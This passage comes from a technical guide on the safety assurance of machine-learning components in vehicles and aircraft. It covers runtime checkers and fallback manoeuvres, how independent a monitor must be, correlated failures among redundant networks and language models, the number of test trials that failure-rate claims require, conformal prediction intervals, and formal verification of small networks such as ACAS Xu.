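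The checker can also send information to the network. In a second simulator, nuPlan, it sent the driving software the location of the missed obstacle so that the software could plan a way around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) with an obstacle in its lane. In CARLA, it had completed none, but the driving software was different, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra information alone.

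Using lane data makes the checker less safe when the network gets both the obstacle and the lane wrong. The checker may then place a real obstacle in the next lane and fail to brake, where the older checker would have braked. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error directly causes an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the checker. If both errors occur, the probability of an unsafe action is f₁ with the older checker and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one. With invented values of f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 with the older checker, 0.7 with the new one and 0.9 with no checker.

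Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from the guarantee. They say faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes compared with the older checker, but their formula shows that it can make the car less safe. The exclusion would matter little if the two errors almost never coincided, but in these tests a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data.

### When no safe state exists

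Stopping a vehicle protects people in a city street, but may endanger them on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. An airliner in flight cannot stop. Where stopping is unsafe or impossible, the fallback has to be a manoeuvre that the system has enough resources to complete, and the recoverable set has to account for the resources the manoeuvre uses.

In the DLR landing trials, the fallback was to abort the landing and, for example, fly to another pad. If that takes four minutes of battery power, including the second landing, an air taxi with three minutes left can't use this fallback, even if it is still far from the people below. The checker would have to test the battery before the approach begins, and the fallback requirement would have to state how much reserve is needed. Checkers for cars have a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*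 (2026) observes that they focus on collisions and road edges, and proposes testing whether the vehicle could still finish its mission within its remaining budget after carrying out a command.

The fallback can also be a second plan. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route. A selector predicts where each route would take the aircraft and assesses whether it would stay well clear of the other aircraft. Engineers tested the system with a deliberately defective network and with a moving storm cell. The backup is useful even with a properly trained network, because a mathematical analysis of Boeing's network showed that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

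If neither plan is safe, the selector still has to choose one. F3269-21 requires a priority order when there are several fallbacks, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. A hospital pump may acceptably stop a painkiller for an hour, but stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure could kill the patient. The requirement for a pump delivering the blood pressure drug might be to continue the last dose that passed the check, sound an alarm and have a nurse take over within two minutes.

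### Frequent trips and repeated switching

Each cautious assumption increases the distance at which the checker acts. The simulated lidar in the Synergistic Simplex tests measured only twice a second. If the car in the stopping example had this sensor, the wait until the next check would rise from 0.1 s to 0.5 s and the required distance from 24.25 m to 30.25 m. In dense traffic, the car would then brake for many obstacles that the network was about to steer around. A team can often reduce such braking by improving the checker's sensor or the fallback's brakes, without changing the network.

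Repeated switching is itself a hazard. Suppose the checker triggers at exactly 24.25 m and the fallback brakes for a tenth of a second. The car slows to 14.4 m/s and the distance falls to 22.78 m, but at the lower speed the car needs only 22.6 m. If the switch returned control to the network as soon as the test passed, the brakes would release and the network could accelerate until the checker triggered again. The brakes would go on and off several times a second, and a driver behind could not tell whether the car was stopping.

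The rule for returning control in the requirements table prevents this by requiring a margin of 5 m for 2 s. The handover also needs a limit, because the network and the fallback may hold the steering wheel at different angles. F3269-21 requires designers to prevent such harmful jolts. For the car, the team could, for example, limit the change in steering angle to 5° in the first 0.1 s after a switch.

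## How independent the monitor must be

A monitor or checker prevents harm only if it works at the moments when the network is wrong:

> rate of undetected failure = λ × P(monitor misses | component has failed)

Here λ is the component's failure rate, and the bar means "given that". Teams often replace the last factor with the monitor's average miss rate, which is the share of all dangerous situations that the monitor fails to detect. The two numbers are equal only if the failures are independent, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to miss a dangerous situation when the component has failed.

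In an invented example, a car's network searches camera images for obstacles and overlooks one 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The monitor, a conventional program with its own camera, misses 1 obstacle in 100. If the two fail independently, an obstacle gets past both 10⁻⁶ times per hour. But if a tenth of the network's failures happen in glare that blinds both cameras, the rate is

> 10⁻⁴ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

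which is eleven times worse.

A test of the monitor alone would hardly reveal this. If glare affects one obstacle in 1,000, it raises the monitor's average miss rate only from 1% to 1.1%. Improving the monitor in ordinary light would help little, because the 10⁻⁵ from glare would remain even if the monitor missed nothing in ordinary light.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Two programs can fail together without any shared equipment. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, summarise a theory that explains why. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. If p_A and p_B are the two average failure probabilities, then

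> P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The difficulty θ_A of an input is the chance that a program developed by method A fails on it, and θ_B is the same chance for method B. The covariance of θ_A and θ_B is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

Suppose each program has a 10% chance of failing on the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each then fails on an average of 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying these averages gives one joint failure in a million inputs, but the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If the two methods had trouble with different inputs, the covariance would be negative and the programs would never fail together. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies this theory to neural networks. It lists three properties of design choices that reduce common failures: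 the choices are logically unrelated, their failures have different causes, and neither option is better overall.

### Separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

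Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from California failed on all 323 of those, although it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall. A team that used the California program to monitor the Virginia program, and relied on its average failure rate, would have expected it to be right almost every time the Virginia program was wrong. Comparing their outputs might still have exposed some of the failures, because two wrong programs can give different wrong answers.

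About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson found no fault in the specification that would explain the shared mistakes.

Students wrote the short programs used in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did and concluded. They accepted that several versions may still be more reliable than one, and claimed only that engineers cannot calculate how much more by assuming that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical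 Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### Separately trained networks

A second neural network that does the same task can serve as a monitor, but it may make many of the same errors as the first. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained networks to classify small images and varied how much the networks had in common. Even the most diverse networks, with separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights, had an error correlation of close to 0.60, where 0 means no association and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

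If two such networks each err on 1% of images, the second is wrong on 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.99 ≈ 60% of the images that the first gets wrong. As a monitor for the car, the second network would stop only about 40% of the failures, compared with 99% if their errors were independent, and undetected failures would occur at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Gottschalk and colleagues managed to train networks with uncorrelated errors, but the individual networks became less accurate. The 0.60 correlation was measured on simple academic image sets, so it is a reason for caution but not a figure to use for a car.

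Researchers have found the same pattern on a larger scale in language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both the component and a learned monitor with better models could make their failures more correlated. Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee independence. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a connection between them.

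Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Selecting models for diversity still helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the outputs of 38 models to estimate how differently they generate text, and found that groups chosen for this difference agreed on a wrong answer less often.

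### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem of hard inputs by making a different claim about the monitor. Instead of estimating how often it misses, they estimate the probability q that it contains any fault at all that could make it miss. Their argument has three steps:

1. A monitor without such a fault never misses.
2. A monitor with one is assumed, pessimistically, to miss every failure of the component.
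3. Whether the fault exists is a fixed fact about the monitor, so a hard input does not make it more likely.

The third step makes it legitimate to multiply. With M for the rate of undetected failures caused by anything the component and the monitor share, such as a sensor, the result is

> rate of undetected failure ≤ M + λ × q

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for very simple software that engineers have verified mathematically. Here q is the estimated probability that the design has a fault, and every car in a fleet has the same design. If q is 1 in 100, there is a 1% chance that every car has the fault and a 99% chance that none does.

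Under this argument, a single missed failure in final testing disproves the monitor's perfection, and the team then has to replace it. A learned monitor with a known error rate cannot qualify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) keeps machine learning out of the monitor's decision rules because it might make the rules impossible to verify.

The car's camera monitor does not qualify either, since it misses 1 obstacle in 100. The few lines of code that compare a measured distance with the stopping distance might qualify. If q is 1 in 1,000, they would add at most 10⁻⁷ undetected failures per hour. How reliably the sensor detects the obstacle is a separate matter, and no proof about the code removes the 10⁻⁵ per hour due to glare.

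The monitor must also check for the right condition. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the aircraft was required to treat any roll rate that high as a sign of faulty data and trigger a reset. The reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

Finally, assessors may doubt both parts for the same reason, for example if a failed test suggests that the developers misunderstood the hazard. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continues this work with a rule that Littlewood and Rushby give as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that the component fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that q is below 1 in 10,000, can be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million.

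### What to separate

"The monitor shall be independent" is untestable. The team has to name what the monitor may not share with the component, as in these sample requirements for the car:

| Separate | Shared failure it prevents | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare or dirt hides the obstacle from both | The monitor shall measure distance by lidar and use no camera data |
| Method | The same inputs are hard for both | The monitor shall contain no trained model |
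| Data | Both inherit the same wrong labels or missing cases | Engineers shall set the monitor's thresholds on recordings not used to train the network |
| Hardware | A crash, overload or power cut stops both | The monitor shall have its own processor, clock and power supply |
| Team and source documents | Both rest on the same misunderstanding | Engineers who did not specify the network shall derive the monitor's rules from the hazard analysis |

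For a perception network, separate sensors are probably the most useful form of independence. If the car's monitor used lidar and missed only 2% of the obstacles that glare hid from the camera, the undetected rate would fall from 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A separate computer or team would not have changed the glare figure. Gottschalk and colleagues also found that different sensors reduced correlation more efficiently than separate training did, though not to zero. Their "sensors" were different views of three-dimensional digits, so the size of the effect may differ for real cameras and lidar.

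After a separate sensor, the next priority is a separate method of interpreting the data, because a new sensor is of little use if the same software interprets its output. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that a guard that relies on the component's perception model misses whatever the component misses. A monitor that uses a simple rule, unlike one that uses a second network, can also support a claim of possible perfection.

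Separate training data and separate teams are worth having, but they are weak evidence that a monitor is independent. The 0.60 correlation occurred despite separate training data, and Knight and Leveson's programs shared faults even though separate teams wrote them. In their first analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. A new team helps more if it also works from a different document. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case, because the component's own requirements may contain mistakes.

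Without separate hardware, a fault in the network's software could stop the monitor, but separate hardware doesn't help when neither program recognises an obstacle. Heyn and colleagues report that preventing interference between the network and the monitor can complicate the design. Under EASA's guidance, none of these separations allows the team to use a lower assurance level for the network.

### Counting joint failures

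A monitor's miss rate can change as the network it monitors is trained, even if the monitor uses a separate sensor and a simple method. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using a simulated car driven by a network. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar to trigger emergency braking. They compared five stages of the network's training on 2,400 scenarios, without changing the monitor.

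| | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

These figures are for the lightest traffic. The later network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the later network alone had 26% fewer crashes than the earlier one, but with the monitor it had 18% more. A team that assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have underestimated the later network's crash rate by an average of 39% across all traffic levels. The simulated car crashed far more often than any real product would, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

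One study's method is a good model for a joint-failure test. The researchers recorded each run without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor and allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept an earlier false alarm from slowing the car and preventing the situation they wanted to test.

A good network fails too rarely for engineers to wait for failures, so they deliberately cause faults and disturbances, a method called fault injection. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides a toolkit for doing this to cameras, lidar and radar. It warns that separate sensors may not help when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. Tests should include such combinations as well as single faults.

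The team then counts how many of the provoked failures the monitor missed, and weights each cause by its share of the network's failures in real use. For the car with the lidar monitor, the invented results might be:

| Cause of the network's failure | Share in real use | Provoked | Missed by the monitor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 200 | 4 (2%) | 0.20% |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 1.50% |
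| Delay in a shared data link | 1% | 50 | 50 (100%) | 1.00% |
| Everything else | 84% | 500 | 5 (1%) | 0.84% |
| Total | 100% | 950 | 119 | 3.54% |

The undetected rate is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about three times the estimate that considered only glare. The unweighted share is 12.5% (119 of 950) because the test contained far more rain and delays than real driving does. Giving the monitor its own data link could remove over a quarter of the risk.

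*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the improvement expected from independence that a set of programs achieves. By this measure, the original two-camera car scores 90%, even though its undetected rate is eleven times too high. A safety requirement should therefore limit the share of the network's failures that the monitor misses, for example: "The monitor shall miss at most 1 in 25 of the network's failures, weighted by cause."

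No list of common causes of failure is complete, so the estimated probability that the component and its monitor fail together should allow for unknown causes. Littlewood and Rushby report that British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability of common-cause failure below 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence looks.

### Letting the monitor use the component's information

A monitor that shares nothing with the network has less information and may raise more false alarms. Bansal and colleagues found that their car completed more routes when the monitor used the network's lane data. But sharing also creates a new way for one fault to disable both the network and the monitor.

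In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system blocked its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had reported their own failure. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the device always trigger the warning.

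Sharing the network's outputs with the monitor is dangerous when those outputs can cancel an alarm. If the car's monitor ignores obstacles that the network places in the next lane, and the lane is wrong in 2% of the network's failures, sharing raises the rate of undetected failures by up to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, from the existing 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The team can avoid this by allowing shared data only to raise alarms, but then the monitor can't use lane data to cancel unnecessary braking, which is the main benefit of sharing it. If the extra risk fits within the failure budget, the requirement should name each output the monitor may use and each alarm it may cancel, and the joint-failure tests should include cases in which that output is wrong.

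## Showing that the requirements are met

Many of the contract's requirements specify a failure rate for the network or its monitor. The most direct way to show that a component meets such a rate is to run it many times and count the failures. This works for moderate rates, but for the lowest ones it would take thousands of years, so teams have to combine testing with other evidence.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

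Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs enough trials that a component failing at exactly the permitted rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Showing that a component meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials. The same formula gives the 299 images for a 1% error rate and the 59 failures for a monitor's 95% detection rate.

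Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that passing such a test with "95% confidence" does not mean the component has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

Some assessors report an average estimate instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a Bayesian formula equivalent to (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). After 3,000 trials without a failure, the formula gives 1 in 3,002, about a third of the 95% limit from the same data. A requirement has to specify which of the two figures it limits.

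A component that only just meets its requirement will usually fail the test. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the component's true failure rate is half that, it gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it succeeds 74% of the time. The team can plan for a few failures, but then needs 4,742 trials to allow one failure and 6,294 to allow two.

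After a failure, developers often fix the fault and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports an older finding that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the failure came on trial 500, this method requires 4,242 more trials, compared with 2,995 after a restart. If it came on trial 2,500, this method requires only 2,242 more, so restarting is stricter. Developers usually fix a network by retraining it, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts test evidence only for the version tested. The team should therefore commit in advance to whichever number is larger.

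### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

At the lane-centring case's limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the rule requires 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one vehicle. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Seeing a single failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also argue against relying on testing to show such low failure rates.

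Extrapolating the improvement from fixing faults does not help much. Butler and Finelli apply this method to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight system's target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

The obstacle is smaller for a function that runs rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.1 million years for a function that runs ten times a second, but 1.3 years for one that runs once a day. Butler and Finelli warn that slower functions usually take longer to test, and that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

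### What counts as one trial

The rule requires independent trials, which successive video frames are not. A three-minute runway approach at ten images a second yields 1,800 images, so 100 approaches yield 180,000. Counting each image as a trial would support a limit of one failure in 60,000 images. But if the outcomes of any two images from the same approach have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials is

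> 180,000 ÷ (1 + 1,799 × 0.5) ≈ 200,

which supports a limit of only 1.5%. A test without failures gives the team no way to measure that correlation. The safer course is to count approaches, in which case 100 successes support a limit of 3% per approach.

How strongly errors are linked from frame to frame depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain or snow as independent between frames, because the precipitation keeps changing. If an oncoming car's reflective surface causes the error, it will recur in every frame. The team therefore needs data on many different cars and, for the landing system, many different runways, since 100 approaches to one runway show little about any other.

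Test results also apply only to the mix of conditions in the test. The National Academies describe medical imaging systems that hospitals trained on a university hospital's data and then used on very different patients, such as military veterans. The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the verification data. That team should also keep the final test set from the developers, because repeatedly adjusting a system to improve its score on one set makes the score unreliable.

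### Covering the conditions

A representative sample can leave out rare combinations of conditions, so the team also needs to check coverage. Suppose the envelope for a taxiing network has three bands each for light, surface, speed and camera tilt, which gives 81 combinations. If the team only requires every pair of bands from different conditions to occur together at least once, nine well-chosen tests can cover all 54 pairs.

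Sahu and Carlan use this kind of measure, called k-projection coverage, where k is the number of conditions combined. A tool compares the labels on the test images with the possible combinations and suggests what to add. Engineers have to filter out unrealistic suggestions, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. A test set that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a dangerous combination of three, such as low sun, a wet surface and high speed.

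Coverage also doesn't measure how often the component fails. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for each of the 81 combinations would take about 243,000 independent trials. Sahu and Carlan prefer new test images that lower the measured performance, because those reveal defects. Choosing images this way makes the measured failure rate higher than the rate to expect in operation. A team that wants both kinds of evidence needs one test set chosen to expose defects and another drawn from expected operating conditions to estimate the failure rate.

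No tool can yet certify that a dataset is complete. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a two-year project for EASA that studied speech transcription for air traffic control, the detection of aircraft damage in photographs, and collision avoidance. The project identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data is complete and representative. None of the methods it tried could isolate even some of these factors, and all gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret. The researchers still found the methods useful for organising an assessment in which the operational design domain (ODD) determines what data to collect and the trained model's behaviour shows what to add.

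The project also examined generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data it has not seen. Mathematicians have derived formulas, called generalisation bounds, that give an upper limit on how much worse a model can perform on such data. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better score could generalise worse. A team should not accept such a score in place of tests on unseen data.

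For robustness, the consortium divides disturbances into five levels: individual pixels, the image's domain, objects, the scene and the whole scenario. A network that tolerates pixel noise may still fail when an unfamiliar vehicle crosses the taxiway. Robustness evidence should therefore specify the level it covers, just as a stability requirement specifies the permitted change.

### Ways to reduce the testing

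Splitting a claim into two parts can shorten the test. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) separates how often a car meets an obstacle from how often its perception fails to handle one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is one missed obstacle per million miles. The team could meet it by showing that the car meets at most one relevant obstacle per 1,000 miles and misses at most one in 1,000 of them. Driving 20,000 miles and meeting no more than 11 obstacles would support the first claim with 97.5% confidence, and about 3,700 encounters without a miss would support the second with the same confidence. Both claims would then hold together with 95% confidence, whereas a direct test would take 3 million miles. The shorter test is valid only if the obstacles in the 3,700 encounters resemble those on the road.

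Splitting the claim between two redundant networks is less promising. If each network misses 1 in 10,000 obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million, and testing each network separately takes 30,000 trials. But a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors raises the joint rate about a hundredfold. In one calculation by Gottschalk and colleagues, almost uncorrelated networks would still need between 37 billion and 494 trillion test frames. Recording 37 billion frames at ten frames a second would take 117 years.

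Simulation can supply far more hours. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. With 10,000 simulators running at ten times real speed, a team could complete 300 million hours in about four months. But if the simulator leaves out an effect that causes one failure per million hours, such as glare from wet paint, the simulated test will never reveal it, and the true failure rate will be at least 100 times the 10⁻⁸ limit. The team can therefore rely on simulated hours only to the extent that it can show the simulator reproduces the causes of failure.

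For a learned component, the most practical approach is usually to rely on a checker for most of the safety claim. If the network may fail once in 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without a failure are enough to show this, and 100 vehicles can complete them in 300 hours each. To keep the system within 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the checker may then miss at most 1 in 10,000 of the network's failures. Testing that miss rate directly would take about 30,000 provoked failures. If the checker is a few lines of ordinary code, engineers can instead verify the code mathematically and test its sensors separately. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk, but calls for new standards and certification processes for AI.

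### Counting earlier evidence

A Bayesian argument combines test results with what the team already had reason to believe. But the usual method needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence detailed enough to support one, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that the team wants to claim. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. When there are no failures, that prior assumes that a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and that any other system fails at a rate just above p. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

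> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a claim of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% takes the following number of trials:

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers do. The ordinary rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

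The saving depends on whether the 90% prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and from the record of similar systems. A good test-set score would only weakly support such confidence in a network on its own. The method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test runs. It also requires a lot of driving when failures occur. To support a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ fatalities per mile after one fatality, it requires 3.9 billion miles even with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand.

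These calculations assume independent trials, and a long run of successes can be a reason to doubt that assumption. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor assign some probability to test outcomes being correlated. Confidence in the claim then rises at first but later falls as failure-free tests accumulate, because a very long run without failures makes it more plausible that the tests were unrepresentatively easy or that the scoring method missed failures.

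Confidence does not fall in this way if there is some chance that the software is perfect, as there might be for a simple checker. It instead levels off at about θ ÷ (θ + φ), where θ is the initial confidence in perfection and φ is the probability that successes and failures tend to cluster. With θ at 70% and φ at 10%, it never exceeds 87.5%. To raise confidence further, the team needs evidence about the tests themselves. For example, it could plant known errors among the outputs to see whether the scoring catches them.

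The test record also has to count misses separately from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's monitor that made 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two misses. If only 100 of those decisions called for an intervention (an invented figure), the monitor missed 1 in 50, but a log that records only four failures in 50,000 decisions would not show this. The paper shows that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse logs even when they try to be cautious.

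### Turning past errors into an interval

A failure rate describes the component's performance over many outputs, but a controller may also need to know how far to trust each one. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data, which played no part in training, to put an interval around every new output. Suppose a team wants an interval that contains a taxiing aircraft's true distance from the centreline 80% of the time:

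1. The team runs the network on nine held-out images with known distances.
2. It sorts the errors by size: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 1.20 m.
3. It adds one to the number of images and multiplies by the desired coverage, rounding up if necessary: (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8.
4. It takes the eighth-smallest error, 0.70 m, as the margin.
5. The system adds this margin on both sides of each new estimate, so 2.0 m becomes 1.3 to 2.7 m.

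If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, the error is at most 0.70 m. This reasoning uses only the network's outputs, so it also works for a network that cannot be inspected.

Very high coverage still needs a lot of data. Nine images cannot give a 95% interval, because step 3 would require the tenth-smallest of nine errors. The minimum is 19 images for 95% and 999 for 99.9%. The 80% coverage is an average over all the sets of nine images the team might have drawn. A particular set has about a 7% chance of giving an interval with less than 60% coverage. To be 95% confident of at least 99% coverage, the team can use the largest error among 299 independent images. The rule for failure rates gives the same number of images.

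Coverage is also an average over conditions. If 5% of images show dusk, an interval with 90% coverage overall could miss the true distance in all of them, provided it covered 94.7% of the rest. A team that needs a guarantee for dusk has to calculate a separate margin from dusk images. If a new camera or a new airport makes the errors larger, the guarantee no longer holds.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to two versions of a network that draws a box around the runway. Another program then looks for the runway's corners inside the box, and its estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable if fewer than three are visible. The box must therefore contain the whole runway. The original boxes overlapped well with the runways, but very few enclosed them completely.

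The researchers calculated a separate margin for each side of the box. They aimed for 70% coverage overall and divided the permitted 30% of failures equally among the four sides. They compared margins of a fixed number of pixels with margins proportional to the size of the box:

| Network and type of margin | Runways fully enclosed | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
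| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four versions exceeded the target, probably because dividing the failures among the sides is cautious. The experiment shows that a small enlargement can greatly improve the boxes, but 70% is far too low for a landing system. Coverage of 99.9% would need larger boxes and at least 3,999 images to set the margins, more than the 2,315 in the whole test set. The guarantee also applies only where the network has drawn a box around the runway, so the team still needs a separate limit on missed runways.

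### Proving properties of a network

Tests check only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input within a stated range. Producing such a proof requires the network's weights, so an integrator with a sealed component has to ask the supplier to provide it.

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes a − b, another computes b − a, and both replace negative results with zero. The network outputs their sum. Suppose this output must never exceed 1.5. Each neuron can produce at most 1, so adding their limits gives 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second neuron produces zero and the output is at most 1. If b is larger, the first neuron produces zero and the output is again at most 1. These cases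 cover every permitted input, so the requirement always holds.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, up to 2³⁰⁰ for the 300-neuron collision-avoidance network. Proof tools avoid most of these cases by first calculating the range of each neuron's possible input values. If the range shows that a neuron is always on or always off, the tool doesn't need to check both possibilities.

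That network belongs to the best-known example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design looks up the advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. In 2017, Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used these networks to test a proof tool called Reluplex. One property, in words, was:

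> If the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, and both are fast, the network shall not advise "clear of conflict".

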